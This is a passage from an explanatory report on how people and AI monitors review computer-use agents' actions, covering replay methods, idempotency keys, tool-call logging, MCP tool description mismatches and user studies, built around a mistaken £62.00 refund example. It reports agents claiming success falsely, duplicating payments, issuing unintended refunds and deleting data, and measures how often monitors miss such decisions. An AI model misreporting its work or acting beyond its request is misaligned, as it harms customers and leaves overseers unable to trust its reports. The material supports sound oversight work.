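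**Running the actions on a restored snapshot** starts from a saved copy of the computer and its data, taken before the mistake. If the recorded click produces a £62.00 refund on the copy, the click was enough to cause it. The reviewer can then restore the copy, click "Refund item" instead and see whether the amount falls to £18.50. The other two kinds of replay don't allow this test.

A snapshot covers only what somebody saved. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* that agents on separate virtual machines can still interfere with each other through email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If the shop uses an outside payment company, the restored copy could send that company a real request, so the reviewer has to connect the copy to a test account first. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that restoring a snapshot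 is slow and takes a lot of storage, while repeating the actions to reach the same state is prone to random errors.

Named calls can replay very faithfully in a controlled setting. For *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) re-executed 200 recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications with their own databases, and reproduced all of them. In a further re-execution that required the same database contents, sequence of calls and error, 179 of the 200 passed. AppWorld supports deterministic replay, so replay will probably be less faithful on a company's live systems.

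### Why replayed clicks miss

Click coordinates are useful only while the screen layout stays the same. Suppose the shop adds a 70-pixel notice above the refund buttons the day after the mistake. "Refund item" now runs from y 1060 to 1120, where "Refund full order" used to be, and a replay of the click at (1824, 1080) refunds only the mug. The reviewer would see the recorded action produce the correct result and might clear the agent.

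Timing causes similar problems. A replay that waits two seconds for a page that takes three to load will click on the old page. A pop-up can cover the button and receive the click instead. Changed data can also make a replay fail even when the layout is the same, because an order that already has a full refund may no longer show either button.

Scripts that look for controls instead of coordinates can break too. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) tested 60 workflows on four web applications before and after software upgrades. Fixed Playwright scripts completed only 4 on the new versions, though none of the failed scripts reported success. A more flexible method, which turned earlier runs into reusable programs, completed 42 but also reported success on 11 that had the wrong result. Such false successes are worse for a reviewer than replays that stop.

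### Why repeating a call can repeat its effect

An API call is easier to replay than a click because it doesn't depend on a button's position, but this also makes it easier to refund a customer twice by mistake. The risk is greatest when the log contains a request but no response. If a `create_refund` call timed out, the shop's system may never have received it, may have issued the refund even though the reply was lost, or may still be processing it. Sending the request again is safe only if the original never takes effect.

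Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a sandbox that recorded every effect. When a refund-like action had gone through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Across all nine models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes with a duplicate, so an agent's closing message is poor evidence that an action happened only once.

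The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller sends with a request. The service carries out each key once and answers any repeat with the original result:

```
create_refund(order_id="4471", scope="order",
              idempotency_key="a7f3")
```

When Li's sandbox accepted keys on every action that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents reused the original key in 432 repeats after a delayed request, and none of these produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second.

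In a small pilot with one local model, Trofimov and Novikov found that keys supplied by the model didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new key when it rewrote its code. A reviewer can avoid this by copying the key from the log instead of asking the agent to write the call again, but the key may have expired. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the service stores a key for 24 hours by default. Under that rule, repeating the refund call two days later could send another £62.00.

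Recorded responses are safer for a review. The replay program intercepts each call and returns the response from the log, so nothing reaches the shop. Li describes a tool, AgentRewind, that treats outside calls this way because it can't undo them. A reviewer can test how the agent or harness handled the shop's response, but not whether the response was true. If the agent makes a different call during the replay, the program has no recorded response to return.

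### How EchoPath finds the target again

To replay a click, a program can look for the original target on the current screen. EchoPath (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, September 2026) does this to repeat office tasks cheaply after an agent has completed them once. Its recording layer, ActionLens, saves a screenshot before each action and another shortly after it. It also stores the screen size, the image size and the scale factors between them, so that a replay on another screen doesn't have to rely on the raw coordinates.

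EchoPath cuts a small picture of the target from the old screenshot and slides it across the current one, trying sizes from half to twice the original. Each position gets a similarity score *γ*, usually a correlation between the two sets of pixels, which is close to 1 when light and dark areas fall in the same places. EchoPath accepts the best match only if

*γ_best* ≥ 0.78 and *γ_best* − *γ_next* ≥ 0.02

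where *γ_next* is the best score elsewhere on the screen. The 0.02 margin is there because screens often contain controls that look alike. Without a clear winner, EchoPath rejects the step before it clicks.

The new click goes to the same relative position inside the matched picture. Suppose the stored picture is 120 pixels wide and 40 tall, with the refund click at its centre. After the 70-pixel notice appears, the best match has its top left corner at (1764, 1130):

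1764 + 0.5 × 120 = 1824

1130 + 0.5 × 40 = 1150

The click has moved down 70 pixels along with "Refund full order". If the mouse uses different units from the screenshot, EchoPath divides by scale factors it calculates from the current screenshot and screen size.

Zhao and colleagues tested the whole system on 159 desktop tasks that agents had already completed at 1920×1080, repeating them at 1600×900. They compared EchoPath with Synapse, which gives the agent its earlier run as guidance and lets it plan each step afresh.

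| Method | Tasks completed | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath, GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 s |
| EchoPath, Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 30,503 | 139.3 s |
| EchoPath, Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 19,928 | 130.5 s |
| Synapse, GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 s |

The savings are large, but with GPT-5.5 about one in eleven repeats of previously successful tasks still failed. In a separate test of 200 clicks on resized screenshots, EchoPath accepted 190 matches and placed 188 of them within two pixels of the right point. Resizing doesn't rearrange a page, so this test is little evidence of how well EchoPath would work on a redesigned one.

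EchoPath did less well at checking whether the screen was in a suitable state to begin. It accepted 11 of 50 unsuitable starting screens, even though the researchers had taken the unsuitable screens from a different application whenever possible. Someone replaying a refund should therefore confirm the order number independently.

A successful EchoPath replay shows that the procedure still works, but it doesn't reconstruct the original session. EchoPath leaves out steps that a model classifies as unnecessary, and it can use a model to find a target when the picture search fails. To learn what the agent did the first time, a reviewer needs the original ActionLens record.

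### Turning two screenshots into a list of changes

Viewing a long recording is slow, and much of what a reviewer wants from it is what each action changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have a model write this down as a "behavior narrative":

1. Take a screenshot before the action and mark where the pointer will act. A click gets a red circle.
2. Run the action, wait three seconds and take another screenshot.
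3. Enlarge the area around the pointer's final position in the later screenshot, and outline that area on the full image.
4. Give the model both screenshots, the enlarged area and the action, and ask it to list what changed.
5. Keep the changes that matter to the task, in order, and add the first and last screenshots of the run.

The instructions tell the model to rely on the marker over the coordinates and never to assume an action worked without clear evidence in the images. For the refund, the entry might be "Clicked 'Refund full order'. The page now shows '£62.00 refunded'." The three-second wait gives slow pages time to load but may miss a brief message.

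The researchers tested narratives by having a model choose the best of ten attempts at each task in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. GPT-5 Mini made the attempts, which succeeded 49.8% of the time on average.

| What the choosing model received | Success rate of chosen attempts |
|---|---|
| Behavior narratives | 60.2% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |

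Describing changes worked better than describing screens one at a time. The comparison with screenshots is less fair, because the model could take only 50 images in total, five from each attempt. No one tested whether narratives help a human reviewer.

Narratives can also be wrong about the details a reviewer needs. With attempts by GPT-5, the researchers traced eight bad choices to errors in the narratives. In one, an agent set a photo's vibrancy to −17 and the narrative gave it as 17, although the model had an enlarged view. On a payments page, a missing minus sign could make a refund look like a charge. The reviewer should read amounts from the original image or, better, from the shop's data.

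*VisCritic* (2026) compares the same kind of before-and-after pair while the agent is still working. In its example, an agent clicks "Share" instead of "Order", and the mistake is visible because the wrong thing appears. Both methods can detect a change only if it appears on the screen.

### What the screen doesn't show

Many changes never appear on the screen. The full refund might return every item to the stock count, which is on a page the agent didn't open. An application might save a file in the background, or fail to save it, without any visible change. The shop's server might email the customer that the whole order is cancelled, and the worker's browser wouldn't show the message.

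Abrich puts the problem in terms of probability. If the screenshot contains no information about a hidden result, then for runs with the same visible screen:

*P*(accepted and wrong) = *P*(accepted) × *P*(wrong)

If 10% of the shop's confirmation emails fail without any sign on the page, then on average 10% of the runs a reviewer accepts from screenshots will lack a confirmation email, however carefully the reviewer looks.

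In Abrich's test on 160 desktop runs, a model comparing the first and last screens caught 52.1% of the failures that agents had reported as successes. Abrich attributes the remaining 45% or so to files, mail folders and settings that the screenshots couldn't show. The model was small and belongs to a tool that Abrich develops, so the exact share matters less than the kinds of failure.

Cui and colleagues measured how much it helps a checking program to look beyond a run's recording. Their program could study the screenshots, run commands and operate the application. On one set of desktop runs, its verdicts agreed with the benchmark's own checks 83.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% when it had only the recording. Most of the gain came from opening the application and looking, which a human reviewer can do too.

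A wrong value can also look right in the agent's report. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand et al., 2026) tested six agents on 28 Windows tasks, including work in a dental practice's patient database. One agent added a new patient and reported success with plausible details, but the stored insurance number was 4212505 instead of the specified 1234567890. With expert-written instructions, the share of runs ending in a false report of success ranged from zero for two agents to 28.6% for another.

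### Checking the application's own records

The remedy is to read the result from wherever the application stores it. Abrich's tool has a series of checks, each further from the agent's own screen, which would apply to the refund like this:

| Check | For order 4471 | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Same screen | Read the message after the click | The page reported a refund |
| Reopened record | Load the order again | The shop's software stored a refund |
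| Separate session | Open the order in another read-only login | The result exists outside the agent's browser |
| System of record | Look up the order in the payment ledger | How much the shop refunded, and how many times |

The tool also records the weakest check that a run relied on. It is good practice to include this in a written finding, because "Refund confirmed" alone could refer to any row of the table.

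Checking one place may not be enough to establish what changed. In 24 runs of hospital administration tasks, reloading a single browser tab cut the share of unnoticed failures from 70.8% to 45.8%. It also flagged five correct runs as failures when their results were spread across several tabs.

The reviewer should also look for changes that nobody asked for. Reintjes and colleagues compared the database and files before and after each run and accepted only the changes that the task required. For the refund, the same comparison would show the extra £43.50 and any change to another customer's order.

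A comparison can find no difference even when the agent changed something. Trofimov and Novikov's database snapshots didn't show the expected change in 51 of 200 runs, although in 49 of those the request had reached the server. Their tool had once skipped large tables, which made every shopping cart look unchanged. They also initially labelled seven runs harmless because the snapshots matched, but the agents had written to tables that the snapshots didn't cover. Before relying on a "no change" result, a reviewer should make a known change and confirm that the comparison finds it.

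Searching the log for repeated calls is not enough to find all the harm an agent did. Trofimov and Novikov's automatic search found 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all the harm, because agents also deleted data or ordered the wrong product on the first attempt.

Stored data can't replace the screenshots either. *StatePortal* (2026) notes that checks of a program's internal state can miss failures visible only on the screen. If the ledger had the correct £18.50 but the page showed "£62.00 refunded", the worker might try to recover money the shop had never sent.

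### Matching the refund to the ledger

Suppose the shop's payment ledger has this entry, with the time from the shop's server:

```
10:14:04.600  R-2093  order 4471  refund  £62.00  completed
```

The harness recorded the click at 10:14:07.310, almost three seconds after the refund's timestamp. A reviewer who took both times literally would conclude that the refund came before the click, and might blame a colleague or an earlier step.

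The order search provides a way to compare the clocks. The harness pressed Return at 10:13:59.900, and the server logged the search at 10:13:57.000. If the ledger uses the same clock, its times need about 2.9 seconds added. Network delay makes this approximate, but it puts the events in a sensible order:

| Harness time | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:07.290 | Screenshot before | Order 4471 open, both refund buttons available |
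| 10:14:07.310 | Click at (1824, 1080) | The pointer was on "Refund full order" |
| 10:14:07.500 | Ledger entry R-2093, corrected | The shop refunded £62.00 |
| 10:14:09.402 | Screenshot after | The page reported "£62.00 refunded" |

The order number, amount and timing all match, so the click almost certainly caused the refund. A colleague refunding the same order within the same fraction of a second would leave similar evidence, and the name on the ledger entry may not show who acted. If the harness had also saved the browser's request to the server, including the request's identifier, the reviewer could match the click to the ledger without relying on clocks.

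A named call makes it easier to establish what changed. The response to `create_refund` can include the reference R-2093, which the reviewer can use to find the ledger entry. The reviewer still has to open the ledger, because the call may return "accepted" before the payment company completes or rejects the refund.

Whichever kind of action the agent used, the reviewer should search the ledger for every entry on order 4471, not just the one near the click. A second refund would mean the shop had lost more than £43.50, and a later reversal could mean it had lost nothing. The reviewer should also search the stock system and the outgoing mail for the order. If the server sent the customer a message saying the whole order was cancelled, the shop will need to correct that message as well as recover the money.

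## Reading a log of API calls

Named calls have been easier to review than clicks at most steps so far, but they are so quick to read that a reviewer may accept them without checking. Even a clear call shows only what the agent requested. The effect depends on the shop's code, which isn't in the log, and the log may also lack much else that a reviewer needs.

### What a call record should contain

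Developers often record agents' calls with tracing software, which saves each operation in a program as a "span", a record with a name, a start and end time and some labelled details. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for these records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a format for tool calls. With the default settings, the refund might look like this:

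```
execute_tool create_refund
  gen_ai.operation.name:    execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name:         create_refund
  gen_ai.tool.type:         function
  gen_ai.tool.call.id:      call_81
  gen_ai.tool.description:  Refund one item or a whole order.
```

By default, the record has a general description of the tool but not what the agent asked it to do, so the order number, scope and amount are all missing. Arguments and results are "opt-in" because they may contain sensitive information, so a developer has to turn them on. A log entry for a click on "Refund full order" would be more useful than this default record.

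| What to record | OpenTelemetry's format | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Recommended | `create_refund` |
| Tool version | No field | 2.3, with a hash of the definition |
| Full arguments | Opt-in | Order 4471, scope "order" |
| Response | Opt-in | R-2093, £62.00, completed |
| Caller | Agent's name, ID and version, on the agent's own span | Refund agent, using the worker's login |
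| Approval | No field | None required |
| Link to the request | Conversation ID, on the agent's own span | The worker's message about the mug |

A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, defines the agent's own span. The span's conversation ID connects a call to a session, but a worker may make twenty requests in one session, so the harness should also save the ID of the message that led to the call. It should save the message too, because OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs by default, and a conversation ID is little help if the conversation wasn't saved. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The same arrangement would suit arguments and results.

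The version matters because a tool can change after somebody has approved it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), says that MCP has no built-in way to detect this and suggests storing a hash of each approved definition. The hash would change if the tool had a new description or argument, but not if the shop rewrote only the code behind the tool, so the record also needs the code's version.

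The approval field will often be empty. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, found that 32 of 41 popular open-source agent applications and toolkits have no approval step for ordinary MCP calls by default. An argument such as `confirm=true` doesn't prove that a person approved the call, because the model may have set it itself.

Tracing systems also commonly keep only a sample of spans to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but a developer who wants to review refunds has to exempt refund spans from the sampling. The format may also change, since OpenTelemetry labels it as still in development. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project now maintains it in a separate repository.

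### Identifiers and missing values

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes the number of a line on the order:

```
create_refund(order_id="4471", line_item=88213)
```

This looks more precise than `scope="order"`, but a reviewer can't tell from the call alone whether 88213 is the mug or a £28.00 teapot on the same order. A click log could be clearer here, since the page had the word "teapot" beside the button. The reviewer can look the number up, unless somebody has since edited the order or deleted the product, so it is safer for the harness to save the product's name and price when the agent makes the call.

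Values that the agent left out are harder to notice. Before issuing a refund, a careful agent might check for earlier ones:

```
list_refunds(customer_id="C-204")
Result: []
```

The empty list shows only that the tool found no refunds in the period it searched, though most readers would take it to mean that the customer had never had one. Suppose the tool searches only the last 30 days unless the agent asks for longer, and a colleague refunded the mug six weeks ago. The list is correct, but the agent's new refund is still a mistake. The reviewer needs to see the values the tool used, including any defaults it filled in. Today's documentation may not show them, because a default may have changed since the call. The simplest fix is for the tool to return `"period_days": 30` with its results.

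### Calls that do more than they appear to

One call can change thousands of records:

```
issue_credit(filter="delivery=late", amount=5.00)
Result: OK
```

This cost the shop £200 if 40 orders matched the filter and £20,000 if 4,000 did, but the log would be identical in both cases. Running the filter again won't reliably give the original number, because other orders will have become late in the meantime. If an agent had opened each of 4,000 orders and clicked "Add credit", the log would have thousands of entries, which would be tedious to read but would show that the change was large. The tool should return the number of orders and a list of them. For large changes, it should also offer a preview that returns the same list without issuing any credit, so that a person can check it first.

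Some calls have side effects that a reviewer can't infer from their names. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `save_server`, a tool described only as saving generated code to a file, which also changes the file's permissions so that the computer can run it as a program. Another tool, which was supposed to repeat a message, added a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. A harness that recorded the response would have copied the key into the log.

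MCP lets a developer label a tool as read-only or destructive, which gives a reviewer some warning. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured the use of these labels across 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry. The labels were common but coarse. They can show that a call may change something, but not which records it changes or whether anyone can undo it.

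### Success without the intended outcome

"Result: OK" usually means that a tool finished without an error. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a flight and a hotel at the same time to save time. A log of the run might be:

```
book_flight(price=900)     Result: booked
book_hotel(price=700)      Result: booked
cancel_hotel(id="H-31")    Result: cancelled
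```

All three calls succeeded, but together the bookings cost €1,600. The agent cancelled the hotel to get back under the limit, and the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid €900 for a trip with nowhere to stay. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to add up the prices and compare the total with the budget, which is in the request but not in the calls.

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways the effects of calls can go wrong. In three of them, the agent doesn't know whether a call worked, and it repeats the call, assumes it worked or tries to undo it. Repeating it risks a second payment, as the refund tests in the previous section showed. Undoing it can be just as bad, because if a customer's payment timed out and never went through, a precautionary refund gives away money that the shop never received. In the log, a timeout followed by a successful refund looks like a proper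 correction.

Other errors come from doing things in the wrong order. A company might send a job offer before a manager has approved it, then withdraw the offer when the manager refuses. Both calls succeed, but withdrawing the offer doesn't undo anything the recipient has already done in response to it.

A tool may also report success without doing the work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a connection to an outside service that passed because the program reused a saved response without ever contacting the service.

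Even with a better log format, a reviewer has nothing to check the log against if a payment company offers no way to look up whether a payment went through.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

A reviewer who doesn't recognise a tool will probably read its description, which OpenTelemetry's format recommends recording. But the description is separate from the code, so the two can differ. WebKit's developers raised the same concern about WebMCP.

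Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They count a tool as inconsistent if either of these is true:

*F_described* ≠ *F_actual*, or *E_actual* ⊈ *E_described*

*F* is the tool's purpose and *E* is the set of effects it has on its surroundings. The second condition requires the tool's description to cover all of its effects, but the tool doesn't have to produce every described effect each time. A refund tool is inconsistent if it sends an email that its description omits, but not if it only sometimes sends an email that its description includes.

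The study covered 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. An AI checker compared each tool's description with its code. To reduce bias from the wording of the question, one prompt asked a model whether the two matched, another asked whether they conflicted, and a third settled any disagreement. The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description.

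These figures may be slightly low. People reviewed 200 tools that the checker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 false alarms and 5 misses. If those error rates hold for all 17,030 tools with descriptions, the true share is about 13%, though five misses are few to base an estimate on. But the count includes some descriptions that were only vague, such as "Process some data." The study covers tools as published, so it doesn't measure how often agents use the faulty ones.

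About three quarters of the cases involved what the tool was for, most often because the description claimed something that the code couldn't do. The rest were undeclared side effects. A few of the real cases would be serious for a reviewer:

| Description | What the code does | What a reviewer might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the user's approval, then submits an order to an exchange | Submits the order immediately | Somebody approved the order |
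| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any query and saves the changes | The call couldn't have damaged the data |
| Converts a PDF on the user's computer | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | The document stayed on the computer |

The first is the most misleading of these when a reviewer is checking whether an action was authorized, because the description looks like evidence of an approval that never happened. A reviewer should treat an action as approved only if there is a record of the approval itself.

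### General-purpose tools

The more a tool can do, the less its name reveals. An agent with a tool for running scripts could correct the shop's orders like this:

```
run_script(path="fix_orders.py")
Result: exit code 0
```

As with `exec_py`, the tool's name is the same whatever the script does. The filename suggests a purpose, and the exit code normally means only that the script ended without reporting an error. If the agent has edited `fix_orders.py` since, opening the file now won't show what ran. The harness needs to save the whole script at each call, its output, and a list of the records it changed.

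Calls to database tools vary more in how readable they are. `run_sql("UPDATE orders SET status='refunded' WHERE id=4471")` is quite readable to anyone who knows SQL, but a reviewer has to treat a fifty-line query as a code review.

### Finding the call that matters

A complete, accurate log can still be hard to review, because someone has to pick out the important decision from hundreds of routine ones. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI models do this for software projects. The model, called a monitor, has to identify decisions that the user should check and point to the evidence for them. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples.

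For SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's written specification but left its code unchanged. The monitor has to detect behaviour that the specification no longer covers, such as how a test scores unanswered questions. A different scoring rule could reverse a ranking of AI models.

SilentSwap keeps each project's specification but changes five behaviours in its code. Every change passes the project's existing tests. In one example, a program that required an exact answer now accepts one with a similar meaning.

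FeedbackTrace is the closest to an API log. It uses real sessions between people and coding agents in which the user later objected to something, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor receives the history up to that objection, with every tool call next to its result.

#### The evidence graph

Sun and colleagues also tested a way of organising this material, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without calling an AI model. For a session, it works as follows:

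1. Split the history into pieces, keeping the original text and location of each.
2. Group the pieces that belong to one activity into a demand, an action and a response.
3. Group related activities by task, and link groups that have an explicit connection.
4. Give the monitor the activities task by task, in their original order, with the current task marked.

In the refund example, the request for one mug, the call with `scope="order"` and the response of £62.00 would appear together, even if the agent had made fifty other calls in between. For code, the program instead selects the conditions, operations and results that match the specification.

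The table gives scores for three of the eight models tested, first with the original material and then with the graph. A perfect score is 1.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | SilentSwap: changed code located | FeedbackTrace: some key evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.428 → 0.570 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.188 → 0.258 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
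| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

The graph usually helped, but scores were still low. FeedbackTrace gave a monitor credit for citing only one piece of the reference evidence, yet no model did so in more than 61% of sessions. Long histories made it harder. Without the graph, the average score for three models fell from 0.667 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.422 on the longest third.

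This is good evidence that putting calls and results into a structured log doesn't make the important decisions easy to find. The evidence comes from models working on software, not from people reading logs of clicks, and newer models may do better. The SpecGAP and SilentSwap scores in the table also depend on the judgments of two other AI models. FeedbackTrace has one target decision per session, so a monitor that cited only evidence for another questionable choice would have received no credit.

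### How developers review agents' work

Software developers have reviewed agents' output for longer than most people, and their habits suggest what to expect from other users. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily.

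The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, and instead noticed indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly.

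The developers talked most about reviewing the result, which they found hard because they hadn't written the code. One had spent "quite a bit of time" understanding a program to change something like a font size. Asking the agent to fix a mistake made more work, because it might also change other parts of the code, and the developer then felt obliged to review everything again.

They coped by taking shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because test results are much quicker to read than code. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code.

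SilentSwap shows the weakness of that argument. All 500 of its changes passed the existing tests, so a developer who checked only the results would have accepted every one. The benchmark includes only changes that passed, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. It is also hard to write tests that capture everything the user wants, as the developer's argument requires. For the refund tool, a test that `create_refund` returns "completed" would pass whether the shop paid back £18.50 or £62.00.

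Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of important code, and others reviewed established software more strictly than prototypes. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Interviews also can't measure how many mistakes people missed by taking shortcuts. Still, the participants were experienced and were reviewing work in their own field. A support worker reading a list of API calls has less training for the job and would probably be at least as tempted to check only for "OK".

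### A checklist for reviewable calls

1. Make tools narrow. `refund_item` and `refund_order` are easier to review than one refund tool with options, and both are far easier than `run_script`. If the agent does run a script, save the whole script and its output.
2. Turn on the recording of arguments and responses, and include any default values that the tool filled in. Keep sensitive values in a separate store with restricted access.
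3. Save a recognisable name beside each identifier, such as "blue teapot, £28.00" beside 88213.
4. Have the tool return what it changed, with amounts, a reference number and a count of the records. Include emails and other side effects.
5. Record the version of the tool's code and a hash of its definition.
6. Record whose login the agent used, who approved the call and which message it was meant to answer. Leave the approval blank if the only evidence is a tool's description or a value that the model set.
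7. Update the description whenever the code changes, as Shi and colleagues recommend, and claim only what the code does. Before release, run the tool on test data and compare everything it changed with its description.
8. Put the request, the call and the response on one screen, and send bulk or irreversible calls to a person before they run.
9. Give a few records to someone who didn't build the tool, with a known mistake in one of them, and ask what the agent did. If they miss the mistake, improve the record before the agent handles real orders.

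## How well reviewers find errors

Researchers measure how well people review by giving them records, some of which contain a mistake, and counting how many mistakes they find. There are only a few small studies of this for computer-use agents, and the results are discouraging. In the most careful one, people whose only job was to judge whether an agent's answer was right accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

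### Reviewing a finished session

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. Every participant worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for supervising an agent that works in a browser. Its trace already has much of what a reviewer might ask for, including the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots that open from the relevant action.

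In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The cart was missing an extra item that the log listed |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent usually didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
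| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a price it couldn't find |

The counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. They measure the person and the agent together, so 10 of 12 isn't the rate at which people missed errors. The estimated price, which came up in six attempts, gives a better idea of that rate. Three of the six participants noticed it, but none of those three reached the right answer.

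The pizza failure is a small example of the problem with "Result: OK". The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log reported three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the steps only if the answer seemed odd. Reviewers who do this would probably miss an estimated ticket price, because the total still looks plausible. Participants didn't always investigate the problems they noticed, either. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

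#### Three ways to summarize a session

The second study tested whether a shorter account would help. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study. This time they reviewed finished sessions, and for each one they answered whether the agent's result was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm from the information given. They saw three kinds of summary, always with the full trace beside it:

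- A flowchart of the agent's main steps.
- A short text explaining the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots.
- A list of the task's requirements, each marked as met or not, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a task about the price of museum memberships, one assumption was that the user didn't want to bring guests.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong results | Accuracy on right results | Average time per result |
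|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so a few different answers would change the comparison. Each kind of summary also had its own tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants took longest with the list of requirements and went back to the original trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the list's advantage may therefore come from the extra checking.

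#### Why a reasonable process reassured people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible process is weak evidence of a correct result, because successful and failed runs often follow the same plan. Suppose that the steps look sensible in 95% of correct runs and 85% of faulty ones. Seeing sensible steps then multiplies the odds that a run is correct by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1. For the refund, a flowchart might read "find order 4471, open the refund options, issue the refund, check the confirmation". This describes both the correct £18.50 refund and the mistaken £62.00 one, because it leaves out how the agent carried out the third step, where the mistake occurred.

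The process did help when a step was missing. One task depended on reviews by people with children, and a participant found the error by noticing that no step had checked for such reviews. A summary of the process can therefore reveal a missing step but hide one that the agent carried out badly.

Just having evidence also reassured participants. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see a screenshot for each criterion they had thought of. When several screenshots supported one claim, participants didn't always look at all of them.

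#### A better interface, with the same number of errors found

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace in one interface. Selecting a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the results in each set were wrong.

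| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the participant found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the participant missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. The intervals are very wide. The interval for accuracy is consistent with anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement, and the one for confidence barely excludes no change.

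The rise from 73% to 77% is a difference of two judgments out of 48 (35 against 37). The reported averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each interface, and that the improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct results with the new one. Participants seem to have been just as likely to miss an error with the new interface, and more confident when they did.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers made the ticks and highlights by hand, but based them on the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface ticked it. In the refund example, an agent that reported "refunded the mug" would get a tick beside "refund one mug only". In a finished product, a model would have to produce the ticks, and it might add its own mistakes.

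Other features of the study could have biased the results in either direction. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life. The tasks were also questions with a right answer, whereas a worker checking a refund can look in the payment ledger, which is usually quicker than repeating a search for museum prices.

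### Watching an agent work

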